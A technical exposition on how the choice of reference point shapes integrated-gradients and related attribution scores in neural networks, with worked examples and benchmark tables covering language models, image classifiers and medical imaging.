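Attribution patching uses the slope at one end of the change, so the result depends on which prompt we treat as the original. If m = v², and v is 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, the score is 2 × 6 = 12 in one direction and −2 × 2 = −4 in the other. IG gives the true differences, 8 and −8, because it averages the slope over the same line both times.

There is more than one way to draw that line inside a network. Marks and colleagues move the activation itself from v′ to v. If only one unit moves and everything else stays as it was on the original prompt, completeness makes the unit's score equal to the drop in m, which is the result of activation patching. But using a separate path for each of 459,000 neurons would save no computation over patching. Arora and colleagues use ten backward passes, so many neurons have to move together, and each score becomes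 a share of their joint effect.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna and colleagues instead move the input from the embeddings of the contrasting prompt to those of the original, which changes the inner activations as well. They average the slope of m with respect to v along this path and multiply the average by the total change in v. Arora and colleagues point out that this isn't quite IG, because v may not change at a steady rate even though the input does.

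A network with one input shows the error. Let the unit be v = x² and the output m = v², and let x go from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 entirely through v, so v's score should be 1. The slope of m with respect to v is 2v = 2x², which averages 2/3 over the path. Multiplying that average by the total change in v, which is 1, gives a score of only 2/3. The score is too low because v changes most late in the path, where the slope is steep, but the average weights early and late slopes equally. An older method called conductance multiplies the slope at each step by the change in v during that step, and gives the correct score of 1. Arora and colleagues note that recent benchmarks still leave conductance out.

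### Zero before a normalization layer

As the LayerNorm example showed, a normalization layer can squeeze nearly all the change on a path from zero into its first steps. It can also make the individual scores enormous. RMSNorm, the version in Llama models, divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all of them. To keep the arithmetic short, we can divide by the length of the vector instead:

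s = c₁ / √(c₁² + c₂²)

The output is 0.6 at (3, 4), (6, 8) and (0.03, 0.04). It is constant along the line from zero through these points, except at zero itself, where the formula is 0/0. IG therefore has no change in output to attribute, so its scores should add up to zero.

They do, but each one is infinite. The slopes at (3, 4) are 0.128 and −0.096. At a fraction α of the way from zero they are 1/α times as steep, because near the origin a tiny step is enough to turn the vector. If the path starts at a small fraction δ of the way instead of at zero, the scores are

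IG₁ = 3 × 0.128 × ln(1/δ) = 0.384 ln(1/δ)

IG₂ = 4 × (−0.096) × ln(1/δ) = −0.384 ln(1/δ)

For δ = 0.01 the two attributions are +1.77 and −1.77, and for δ = 0.000001 they are +5.31 and −5.31. The same pattern holds for any readout that ignores the length of the activation. The sum of zᵢ × ∂s/∂zᵢ over all coordinates is zero at every point of the path, so the attributions sum to zero, but each nonzero attribution grows in magnitude with ln(1/δ).

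With the usual small constant ε under the root, the output at zero is 0, and the scores are finite and add up to 0.6. They are 3.31 and −2.71 when ε = 0.00001, and 3.75 and −3.15 when ε = 0.000001. The scores therefore depend on a constant that an engineer chose for numerical safety and that has almost no effect on the network's outputs.

This happens only if everything that enters the normalization shrinks to zero together. Each transformer layer adds its result to a running sum, the residual stream, and the normalization acts on that sum. Setting one layer's neurons to zero leaves the rest of the stream in place, so the stream's length normally stays away from zero. Using the mean or a contrasting prompt as the reference also avoids the problem, as long as the line from the reference to the input doesn't pass near the origin.

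### Freezing the nonlinear parts

We can also avoid the problem by treating the divisor as a constant, as with LayerNorm earlier. The divisor is 5 at (3, 4), and freezing it there gives the readout s = c₁/5. With zero as the reference, the first concept then scores 0.6 and the second scores 0.

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, rely on this step. They are diagrams of how features influence one another on a single prompt. The method freezes the normalization layers' divisors and the attention patterns (the weights with which each token draws on the others) at their values on that prompt. The remaining paths between features are linear, so the direct effect of one feature on another is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight. This is gradient times activation, with zero as the unstated reference. Zero is easier to handle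 here than in the previous example, because the frozen model keeps dividing by 5 however small the activations become. But the frozen model's output at zero still differs from what the real network would produce there.

Arora and colleagues use a related method called RelP. It freezes the same two things, along with part of the nonlinearity in each neuron, and takes ordinary gradients of the simplified model. The neurons in Llama also multiply two numbers, a gate and a signal. RelP halves the gradient through this product, which gives the same scores as IG from zero, as with s = c₁c₂.

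Attention also multiplies, since each token's contribution is its attention weight times its content. But freezing the weight assigns the whole product to the content, as if the two factors of 2 × 3 scored 0 and 6 instead of 3 each. A feature that only directs attention to the right word therefore gets no credit, even if the answer depends on it. Freezing the divisor leaves out less obvious effects. In the example, c₂ scores 0 even though raising it lowers the output by making the vector longer.

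The attributions that remain after freezing can still be informative. Arora and colleagues applied RelP with a zero reference to 50 questions about state capitals. When the question asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the summed scores of the model's top five next tokens. The researchers sorted 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, some factor changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron from "say a capital" switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

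These tests show that many of the chosen neurons affect the answer, but they are weak evidence that the reference is a good choice. Only a factor of 0 sets a neuron to the reference, and a neuron can change the answer at a factor of −4 even if it contributed little at its normal value.

### Do different references find different circuits?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) compares methods under equal conditions. Its units are whole attention heads and whole MLPs, the blocks of neurons between attention steps. Each method scores the connections between these units, and the test keeps the highest-scoring connections and overwrites the rest with activations from a contrasting prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behavior that the remaining circuit reproduces. The error in the next table is the average distance of faithfulness from 1 over circuits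 of all sizes. The values are for Llama 3.1, as reported by Arora and colleagues. A random ranking has an error of 0.74.

| Method | Reference | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Mean | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching | Contrasting prompt | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
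| IG, moving the input | Contrasting prompt | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG, moving activations | Contrasting prompt | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | Contrasting prompt | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Using a contrasting prompt instead of the mean as the reference nearly halves the average error and lowers it on every task, so the two references must rank the connections differently. But the test itself overwrites connections with activations from the contrasting prompt, whereas scores from the mean estimate the effect of overwriting them with the mean. The result therefore doesn't show that the contrasting prompt is the better reference in general.

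Neither version of IG beats a single slope on average, although IG does slightly better when the methods score whole components instead of connections (0.41 against 0.45). The two versions have the same endpoints, yet their errors on the easy science questions are 0.11 and 0.30, so the route between the reference and the input can matter as much as the reference. Even with a single step, the benchmark's input-moving version differs from attribution patching because it takes the slope at the contrasting prompt.

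Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement by computing scores from 300 pairs of prompts and testing the resulting circuits on 40 others, overwriting every neuron outside the circuit with its mean. About 200 neurons chosen with RelP reproduced the model's behavior almost perfectly, while IG needed more. RelP still did better than IG when they scored from zero instead of from contrasting prompts, whether they overwrote neurons with their means or with zeros. RelP's advantage therefore seems to hold for several references. The references may still select different neurons, since two different circuits can both be faithful.

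The choice of coordinates had a larger effect than any of this. Scoring the MLP's neurons, before the MLP mixes them into its output, gave circuits about 100 times smaller than scoring the coordinates of that output.

### Passing a reference from layer to layer

Tracing a computation through many layers requires scores between each layer and the next, with references that are compatible across layers. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how strongly every feature in one layer of a network affects every feature in the next. They chose IG because they consider it the only method with a certain set of properties, including completeness, implementation invariance and consistency under a change of coordinates. The last of these singles out IG's straight path.

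We can describe a hidden layer with any set of axes, so we can choose them so that one runs along the step from the reference to the activation. The two points then differ only in that coordinate, and all the others should score zero. They do on a straight path, because their values stay constant. On a curved path, the other coordinates change and then return to their starting values, so they can get a nonzero score if the slopes differ on the way out and the way back.

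This determines the path but not its starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues start at zero, after rewriting the network so that an all-zero layer produces an all-zero next layer. They turn the biases into weights on an extra coordinate, as in the proof of the full-gradient formula, and set that coordinate to zero in the reference too. By completeness, the scores for each feature in the next layer then add up to that feature's value, which the next step can divide further.

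Passing one layer's dataset mean through the next layer doesn't necessarily give that layer's mean. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −1 on half the texts and 1 on the other half. The mean input is 0, which the ReLU maps to 0, but the outputs are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. If both layers use their means as references, the scores in one layer account for the distance from 0, while those in the next start from 0.5. The zero reference avoids this mismatch, but it requires switching off the biases, a state no text can produce.

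One objection to integrated gradients (IG) is that it gives the slopes near the reference as much weight as those near the input, and someone who wants to know how a network handles real text may not care about its slopes at zero. Completeness, the requirement that the attributions add up to the total change in output, is also open to doubt. When two features act only in combination, there may be no correct way to divide their effect, and the measured effects of removing each feature need not add up to the total. The best reply is that calling one connection strong and another weak requires a common total. IG also saves compute only when there are many features to score. Removing a single feature takes one extra run, whereas IG takes a backward pass for every step of the path, but the same passes score all the features of a layer.

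To summarize scores over a dataset, Bushnaq and colleagues take the square root of the average squared score, which grows with the distance between the reference and the data, as in the linear model. They combined the scores with a new choice of axes for each layer. The new axes gave sparser connections than principal components did on a small image classifier and on a small transformer trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock). On two language models, Tinystories-1M and GPT2-small, they brought no substantial improvement. This failure is more evidence against the axes than against IG, but it means the case for IG between layers of language models still rests mainly on the axioms.

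A layer's reference can also come from the layer before it. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) splits each layer of BERT-base, an older language model, into its attention part and its MLP part. To explain one token's new vector, it starts the attention path from an artificial sentence in which every token has that token's vector. Attention then averages identical vectors, so the attention weights make no difference, and the scores measure what the other words add. The attention output for this artificial sentence can serve as the reference for the MLP. One drawback is that the token's own score is always zero, because its vector stays the same along the path, so *LIG* has to fill in that score by a separate rule.

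For 1,700 sentences, they multiplied the scores of the two parts together and compared the result with IG over the whole layer. When the whole layer used the same-token reference, the smallest distance between the two sets of scores was 0.214 to three decimals, whether the MLP inherited its reference or started from zero. In all three comparisons, the choice of MLP reference changed the distance by at most about 0.001.

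Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the reference for attention matters much more than the one for the MLP. The evidence about the MLP is clear, but the best attention variants also differed little, by 0.025 in one comparison and by less than 0.01 in the others. In addition, a small distance shows only that the parts agree with the whole, which could happen even if both started from an uninformative reference.

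### References that training supplies

The analyst chooses all of these references, and the network may never have been trained on them. A model can instead learn during training how to represent the absence of a word or concept. Steerling-8B, the language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, is trained to restore words that have been replaced by a mask symbol, with the share of masked words ranging from almost none to almost all. To score the words of a prompt, its developers run IG from the mask symbol's embedding to the actual word's embedding.

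The mask token is a better-founded reference than a zero embedding, because the model has processed masked text throughout its training. Only the two ends of the path from mask to word are states the model saw in training, although the developers describe the whole route as "a path of states the model was trained on". In training, a position holds either a word or the mask, but IG computes gradients at blends of the two, such as 30% word and 70% mask. If only one word changes and the rest of the prompt stays fixed, these blends don't affect the score, which equals the change in output from masking that word. If several words change together, the gradients at the blends determine how the total is divided among them.

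A mask also represents an unknown word rather than a missing one. In "the capital ___ France", the context makes "of" easy to predict, so masking it may hardly change the output. A low score then means that the model didn't need to see the word, even if the word has a role in the sentence.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* scores concepts by multiplying activation by weight. The model adds up its concept vectors just before the final layer, so the readout is linear and the scores for the concepts and a leftover term add up exactly to the output. The reference is again zero, but here training gives zero a meaning for labeled concepts. Each labeled concept's activation is the model's estimate of the probability that the concept is present, so zero means absent. The model also forms concepts without labels, and for these nothing ties zero to the absence of anything a person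 could name.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small network to an existing one and represents each concept by a vector whose length shows how strongly the concept is present. Zero is the reference point, and training pushes the vectors of absent concepts toward it. An attention layer then averages the concepts' contributions, weighting each in proportion to e^(score), where the score measures how relevant the concept is to the output.

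Zeroing a concept in such a layer doesn't delete it. Its contribution vanishes, but its score becomes 0, and e⁰ = 1, so it still takes up part of the average. Suppose concept 1 has the weight factor 3 and contributes 2, while concept 2 has the weight factor 1 and contributes 4:

| Change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 4 | 2.5 |
| Zero concept 1 | (1 × 0 + 1 × 4) / 2 | 2 |
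| Delete concept 1 | (1 × 4) / 1 | 4 |

Zeroing concept 1 lowers the result by 0.5, but deleting it raises the result by 1.5. Neither change equals the loss of concept 1's own term in the average, 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5, because concept 2's share of the attention also grows, from a quarter to a half when concept 1 is zeroed and to all of it when concept 1 is deleted. Rountree and colleagues prove that, in general, zeroing one concept multiplies the attention weights of all the others by the same factor.

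They tested the method on aircraft control, a driving game and bird photographs. On the birds, they zeroed each concept in turn and found that the concepts present accounted for 91.3% of the summed changes in output, compared with 41.6% in a standard concept model. This result is partly due to the method's design, because the vector of an absent concept is already close to zero and zeroing it changes little. The aircraft result is more convincing because that test replaced concept vectors with ones from similar flight situations instead of zero. The concepts present accounted for 94.5% of the effect in that test, compared with 50.0% for an earlier method that represents each concept by one number.

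None of these tests involved text, but every attention head in a language model computes the same kind of weighted average. Replacing a token's vector with zeros doesn't remove the token from that average either.

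## How should a reference be chosen, and can the choice be averaged away?

Steerling-8B's mask symbol can stand for a missing word because training gave it that role. Most networks have no such symbol, so anyone explaining their outputs has to decide what "absent" means. The reference could be an empty picture, an input that leaves the prediction undecided, a similar example or a healthy patient. *IG2* notes that there is no consensus on which is best. Researchers developed most of the proposed references for pixels. These references also work for concepts, because running a reference image through the encoder gives a reference activation, but the tests that support them evaluate pixel attributions.

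### Absence as an empty picture

For photographs, the usual reference is a black image. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates its main weakness with a picture of a killer whale. The image classifier Inception V4 recognized the animal, but IG did not highlight the black parts of its body. A black pixel is no different from a black reference, so its attribution is zero however steep the slope. Every single-color reference has the same problem with pixels of its own color.

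A zero reference can be just as misleading for tabular data. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a zero reference, a blood sugar of zero would get no attribution, even though it would be fatal.

When the reference is zero, a low blood sugar level can get an attribution with a misleading sign. Suppose the risk score is (x − 5)², where x is blood sugar and 5 is a normal level, and a patient has x = 2. The score is 9, compared with 25 at x = 0, so IG from zero gives −16, as if low blood sugar protected the patient. IG from the normal level gives +9. Both comparisons are correct, but a doctor would only ask for the second. For similar reasons, *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) compares heart signals with a resting electrocardiogram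 instead of a flat line.

Photographs have no normal level, so Sturmfels and colleagues consider several other ways to represent missing pixels:

| Reference | How to make it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Most distant image | Move each pixel to the far end of its range | Keeps a lot of information about the original |
| Blurred image | Replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors | Favors edges and fine texture over smooth areas |
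| Uniform noise | Give each pixel a random value | Some pixels match the input by chance |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the input | Some pixels match the input by chance |

Using the most distant image as the reference leaves no blind spot, since every pixel differs from its reference value. But this image makes dark pixels white and light pixels black, so the reference still contains information, including the object's visible outline.

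A network may still recognize a blurred image, even though the image looks emptier to a person. In *Unlearning-Based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) point out that networks trained on blurred or color-shifted copies of pictures can be at least as confident about a blurred image as about the original. They also found that IG from a blurred reference failed on photographs that were already blurry.

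*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) suggests that searching for a fixed reference may be hopeless, because an image that suits every input and also stays close to the data may not exist.

### Absence as a neutral prediction

We can also define absence by the network's output. This avoids cases like the white image that Schrouff and colleagues' network classified with certainty as a vertical bar.

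*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) keeps an empty input as the reference, a "molecule" whose features are all zero, but trains the network to predict 0.5 for it. Each training batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 copies of the empty one labeled 1, and 33 copies labeled 0. Because the two labels were equally common, the best prediction for the empty molecule was 0.5, and the network learned it. A confident positive prediction then leaves about +0.5 to attribute, and a confident negative one about −0.5. If the reference scored 0, a confident negative prediction would leave almost nothing to attribute. The method can't be used to explain an existing network that wasn't trained this way.

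For an existing network, we can search for an input with a neutral output, but there are usually many. In the zebra example, s = 2c₁ − c₂ + 0.5 is zero on the whole line c₂ = 2c₁ + 0.5. Using two different points on that line as references gave picture A's spots attributions of −0.5 and +4.5. With n coordinates, the neutral inputs generally form a surface of n − 1 dimensions, so a method needs another rule to choose one.

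*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes two further requirements for two-class networks. The reference should lie within the range of the data, and it should be the neutral point closest to the input. The paper's search starts at a data point and steps toward a randomly chosen example of the class that currently has the lower predicted probability. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.5. Repeating the search gives many neutral points among the data, and the one closest to the input becomes the reference.

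Morasso and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, including 2,500 simulated brain images. On two datasets with two features each, the search found the same boundary as an exact method. The closest neutral point gave only positive attributions, while more distant ones gave mixed signs. The researchers count this in favor of the closest point.

The maximum-entropy reference had the same effect on ICS. With a linear readout and a positive raw score, the closest neutral point never gives a negative attribution, so spots in picture A get +1.1 even though they lower the zebra score. The positive signs come from the geometry of the reference and are not evidence of a better explanation. Morasso and colleagues recommend looking at the average slope and the distance separately, which recovers the sign of each feature's effect.

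Tan proposed defining an uninformative reference by maximum entropy. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) builds on this idea by choosing a prediction instead of an image as the reference. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the reference is the prediction that gives each class a probability of 0.001.

The method then draws a path from the actual prediction to the uniform one. The square roots of a set of probabilities form a vector of length one, so each prediction corresponds to a point on a sphere, and the path follows the shortest arc between the two points. With two classes, the halfway point between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 is about 0.82 on this arc and 0.745 on a straight line. The method changes the image in small steps so that the network's predictions follow the arc, and adds up the gradients along the way. The image after the last step is the reference.

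On ImageNet photographs, Martino and Tschiatschek compared the method with ten others, including Blur IG, which gradually blurs the image instead of fading it to black. The insertion and deletion tests restore or remove pixels in order of importance. Magnitude alignment also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the changes in the network's confidence.

| Test | Network | FRInGe | IG | Blur IG |
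|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude alignment, insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.597 | 0.443 | 0.577 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.761 | 0.673 | 0.735 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.492 | 0.415 | 0.563 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.709 | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.130 | 0.178 | 0.096 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.240 | 0.271 | 0.174 |

FRInGe improves on IG in every row, but Blur IG does best on the insertion and deletion tests. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest this is because these tests also remove information by blurring.

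The method still involves a choice of reference image, because many images can produce a uniform prediction. The one it reaches depends on limits on the step size and on a preference for smooth images. Scores on most tests were worse without that preference. The steps can also end before the prediction is uniform, and completeness then holds for the image reached.

A uniform prediction is also not neutral in every sense. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so giving every class equal probability still implies a chance of over 10% that the picture shows a dog. Merging the breeds into one class would change the reference.

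### References close to the input

The path from a black image to a photograph passes through faded pictures unlike anything in the training data. A reference closer to the input shortens this stretch. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) looks for such references among the training images. The researchers run all the training images through the network and group them by their raw class scores, into nine groups for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34. Within each group, they pick representative images and weight each by how many others resemble it. To explain a new picture, they find its group and average the attributions computed with 20 of that group's images as references.

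Their justification is the weak dependence property of Srinivas and Fleuret, which requires all inputs in a linear region of the network to receive the same scores. Yang and colleagues argue that a path attribution has this property if the reference lies in the input's own region. This isn't quite right, because the scores still depend on the input's distance from the reference. Suppose the slopes are 3 and 1 throughout a region, the input is (1.5, 1.5) and the reference is (1.4, 1.1). The attributions are 0.3 and 0.4, so the coordinate with the smaller slope ranks first. The groups are also much larger than linear regions, since dividing 1,000 classes into nine groups puts more than 100 classes in an average group.

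The method can still be useful without that justification. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, Yang and colleagues compared it with Expected Gradients, which averages over random training images, and with AGI, which starts from an image altered to change the network's prediction.

| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
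| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |
| AGI | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| IG, black image | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |

Higher is better for insertion and lower for deletion. Local references are best in three of the four columns, though their lead over the next method is at most 0.016. In the fourth, the plain gradient is best by a wide margin, and IG from black does worse than a random ranking.

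Nearby references have a drawback that these tests don't measure. If the references show animals similar to the one in the picture, the features the animals share get little attribution, just as a contrasting prompt hides the computation common to both prompts. The scores help explain why the network ranked this label above similar ones, but reveal little about why it detected an animal at all.

Choi and colleagues derive the reference from what the network has learned. Their method, UNI, has three steps:

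1. Change the network's weights by one gradient step that makes it worse at labeling this image.
2. Record the altered network's prediction for the image.
3. Return to the original weights and adjust the image until the original network gives approximately that prediction. The adjusted image is the reference.

Choi and colleagues define absence by what the network would fail to detect if it partly unlearned how to recognize the image. They want the network's confidence to rise steadily from the reference to the input. For ResNet-18, the rank correlation between position on the path and confidence was 0.97 with their reference, compared with 0.69 for ordinary IG. The insertion score was 0.64 instead of 0.26 (higher is better), and the deletion score was 0.06 instead of 0.10 (lower is better).

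They also altered images slightly to disturb the explanations without changing the label. The correlation between the attributions before and after the alteration was 0.271 for UNI and 0.088 for IG. In both tests of this kind, the published results for ResNet-18 and a Swin Transformer are identical to the last digit. This suggests a copying error, so at least one set may be wrong.

UNI's reference is very close to the input. The change has a total length of 0.25, or about 0.0006 per value if spread evenly over a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. A single brightness step in an ordinary image is about 0.004, so a person might see no difference. This resembles the carefully designed perturbations that Sundararajan and colleagues warned against. UNI has the advantage of perturbing the input itself, so an object from another picture, such as a microscope, can't leak into the explanation. But the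 features UNI removes are ones the network responds to, and they may not match anything a person would call absent.

### A healthy version of the same patient

In medicine, the reference often needs to represent the absence of disease, which can look quite different from the absence of signal. For example, esophageal manometry records pressure in the esophagus as a person swallows, and some disorders show up as missing pressure waves. An all-zero reference matches the recording in the same regions where these disorders are visible, so those regions get almost no attribution.

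Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, therefore require a reference to be medically plausible, close to the patient's own image, and one in which the network detects little evidence of the disease. An image of the same patient without the disease would meet all three conditions, but such an image rarely exists, so they generate one.

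Two kinds of model can generate a healthy version of a patient's image to use as the reference. A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier classifies the patient as healthy, and turns the code back into an image. A diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering toward healthy examples. The diffusion model doesn't use the classifier, so it can't simply find an image that fools the classifier.

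If the generated image differed from the original only where the disease is, every other pixel would have the same value in both and would get zero attribution from IG. Geiger and colleagues prove that a less than perfect image causes a limited error. For a reference b and the perfect healthy image CF*, the distance between the two sets of attributions is at most

C × ‖b − CF*‖

where C depends on the steepness and curvature of the network and on how far the patient's image is from CF*. A closer reference therefore has a smaller worst-case error, although its actual error need not be smaller.

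To test the method, they compared attributions with outlines of the diseased regions. The first number in each cell measures how well the attributions pick out pixels inside the outline, where higher is better. The second is the share of attribution that falls outside it.

| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.19, 85% | 0.12, 92% | 0.39, 65% |
| 50 random training images, averaged | 0.22, 83% | 0.12, 92% | 0.35, 75% |
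| 50 random healthy patients, averaged | 0.24, 82% | 0.12, 92% | 0.37, 74% |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 0.23, 75% | 0.15, 85% | 0.44, 60% |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 0.32, 72% | 0.13, 88% | 0.45, 61% |

A healthy version of the same patient generally works better as a reference than another healthy person, which suggests that matching the patient matters. But even with the best reference, at least 60% of the attribution falls outside the outline.

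Some of the improvement comes from the design, because a reference that differs from the input mainly in the diseased region forces attributions toward that region. But the network's gradients also help to locate the disease. When Geiger and colleagues used the plain difference between the input and the reference as the attribution, without any gradients, between 87% and 97% of it fell outside the outline.

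A healthy reference can also hide a network's mistakes. Suppose a network diagnoses disease partly from a hospital's label in the corner of the scan. If the healthy version of the scan keeps the label, the label gets zero attribution, however much the network relies on it. The explanation would also score higher on an outline test for leaving the label out. References that remove a concept from the activation carry the same risk, because they hold everything else fixed.

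### What averaging over references does

If no single reference is right, it seems natural to use many and average the results. Sturmfels and colleagues describe Expected Gradients, which does this for a chosen distribution D of references:

EGᵢ(c) = average of IGᵢ(c, c′) over references c′ drawn from D

It is faster to sample than to compute a full integral for every reference. Each sample draws a reference and a random point on the path from it to the input, takes the gradient at that point, and multiplies it by the difference between the input and the reference. The average over many samples approaches the average of the full integrals. The attributions then add up to the output for the input minus the average output for the references, but with a limited number of samples, the sum is less accurate than for ordinary IG.

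In a linear model, averaging changes nothing that we couldn't have achieved with one reference. If mᵢ is the mean of c′ᵢ over the distribution, then

EGᵢ(c) = average of (w·vᵢ)(cᵢ − c′ᵢ) = (w·vᵢ)(cᵢ − mᵢ)

This is the attribution from the mean reference. It has the same blind spot, since a feature at exactly its mean value scores zero. Averaging can also hide a disagreement between references. If two equally likely references have 0 and 2 units of spots, the single unit of spots in picture A gets −1 and +1, which average to 0 and make spots look irrelevant.

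When the references are the input plus Gaussian noise, their mean is the input itself, so in a linear model every average attribution is zero, unless clipping to the valid pixel range moves the mean. In a nonlinear model, the averages depend only on how the gradient changes near the input.

When the model is curved, averaging attributions over references generally gives a different result from using the mean reference. For an additive model, the average attribution is fᵢ(cᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ(c′ᵢ), while the attribution from the mean reference is fᵢ(cᵢ) − fᵢ(mᵢ). The gap between them is the same for every input, so it still cancels when we compare two inputs.

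With interactions, it also matters how the concepts vary together across the references. For the product s = c₁c₂, each row of the next table has the same mean reference, (1, 1), but the attributions for the input (2, 3) differ:

| References, equally likely | Average output for the references | Average attributions |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) only | 1 | 2, 3 |
| (0, 0) and (2, 2) | 2 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| (0, 2) and (2, 0) | 0 | 2.5, 3.5 |

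In general, averaging lowers both attributions for this readout by half the covariance of the two concepts among the references. The attributions fall if the concepts tend to occur together, as in the second row, and rise if they tend to exclude each other. With a product of three concepts, the correction also depends on the input.

One reason to prefer real images to noise as references is that neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, while pixels in noise vary independently. Two reference distributions can therefore have the same mean at every pixel and still produce different explanations.

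### Does sampling remove the choice?

Myana and colleagues write that sampling inspired by Shapley values "eliminates baseline dependence". Shapley values average over combinations in which some features keep the input's values and the rest are "absent", so the calculation uses many intermediate points. But it still has to give the absent features a value, which must come from some reference.

We can compute Shapley values for the earlier example, the product s = c₁c₂ at the input (2, 3), with absent concepts set to (1, 0). Raising c₁ from 1 to 2 adds 0 when c₂ is 0 and 3 when c₂ is 3, so its Shapley value is 1.5. Raising c₂ from 0 to 3 adds 3 when c₁ is 1 and 6 when c₁ is 2, so its Shapley value is 4.5. If absent concepts are set to (0, 0) instead, both Shapley values are 3. Averaging over combinations removes the dependence on the order in which concepts are added, but the results still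 depend on the values that represent absence.

Martino and Tschiatschek describe a version of IG that samples a set of references to approximate these combinations. They also describe work that weights candidate references by suitability. A weighted set is another distribution, and someone has to decide what makes a reference suitable. Myana and colleagues use a black image for all the path methods in their experiments, "following standard practice".

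Sturmfels and colleagues conclude, more accurately, that averaging replaces the choice of a reference with the choice of a distribution. The training data is an obvious candidate, but that could mean all images, images of other classes or images of the same class. In the linear model, switching between these distributions changes the average attributions only through the difference in their means.

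The medical results show that the choice of reference can matter more than averaging. On brain scans, averaging over 50 random training images gave worse results than using a single all-zero reference. Averaging over 50 healthy versions of the same patient changed the first measure by only 0.01 compared with using one. Averaging does make the result more stable, because it no longer depends on a single randomly drawn image.

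### The case for an explicit reference

The dependence on a reference can also be seen as useful, rather than as a problem to solve, because the reference specifies which question the attribution answers. "Why did the network give this scan a high score?" is incomplete in the same way as "How much did the stripes matter?", because neither question includes a comparison. Adding "compared with the same patient in good health" completes the first one. Attributions with different references answer different questions, so they can differ without contradicting each other.

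With FRInGe, one can choose a reference to match a specific question. Martino and Tschiatschek note that the target prediction need not be uniform. It could favor one alternative class, so that the attributions explain why the network predicted "wolf" over "husky", or it could be a tie between two classes. For concepts, one could use the average activation of horses as the reference to ask what makes a picture look like a zebra instead of a horse.

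The strength of this view depends on whether the user has a particular comparison in mind. For a doctor who wants to see the signs of disease, a healthy version of the patient is a suitable reference. A developer looking for unknown shortcuts has no particular comparison in mind, and the same reference could be the worst choice because it may keep the hospital's label in place. Random scans from several hospitals would at least vary the label, but they would also vary the patients' anatomy, which would spread the attributions over many harmless differences.

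Searching for unknown problems may therefore require several references, with the results kept separate instead of averaged. If the label scores zero when the reference is the healthy version but high when the references are scans taken elsewhere, that disagreement is a clue that the network may be relying on the label.

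## How can one tell whether an attribution with a given reference is right?

It is useful to know that attributions differ between references, but someone still has to decide which attribution to act on. Researchers often use a deletion test for this. However, the value that replaces a removed feature is itself a reference, so the test favors attributions computed from a similar reference.

### Each reference wins its own test

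Suppose a zebra score is s = 2c₁ + c₂, where c₁ is stripes and c₂ is an upright mane. A picture at (3, 4) then has an output of 10. With the reference (0, 0), stripes get an attribution of 6 and the mane gets 4. With the reference (2.5, 1), stripes get 1 and the mane gets 3, so the ranking reverses.

The next table shows the results of the deletion test with each reference supplying the replacement values. Each cell lists the output after zero, one and two removals, followed by the area under that curve. A smaller area is better.

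| Replacement values | Stripes first, as ranked from (0, 0) | Mane first, as ranked from (2.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10, 4, 0; area 4.5 | 10, 6, 0; area 5.5 |
| (2.5, 1) | 10, 9, 6; area 8.5 | 10, 7, 6; area 7.5 |
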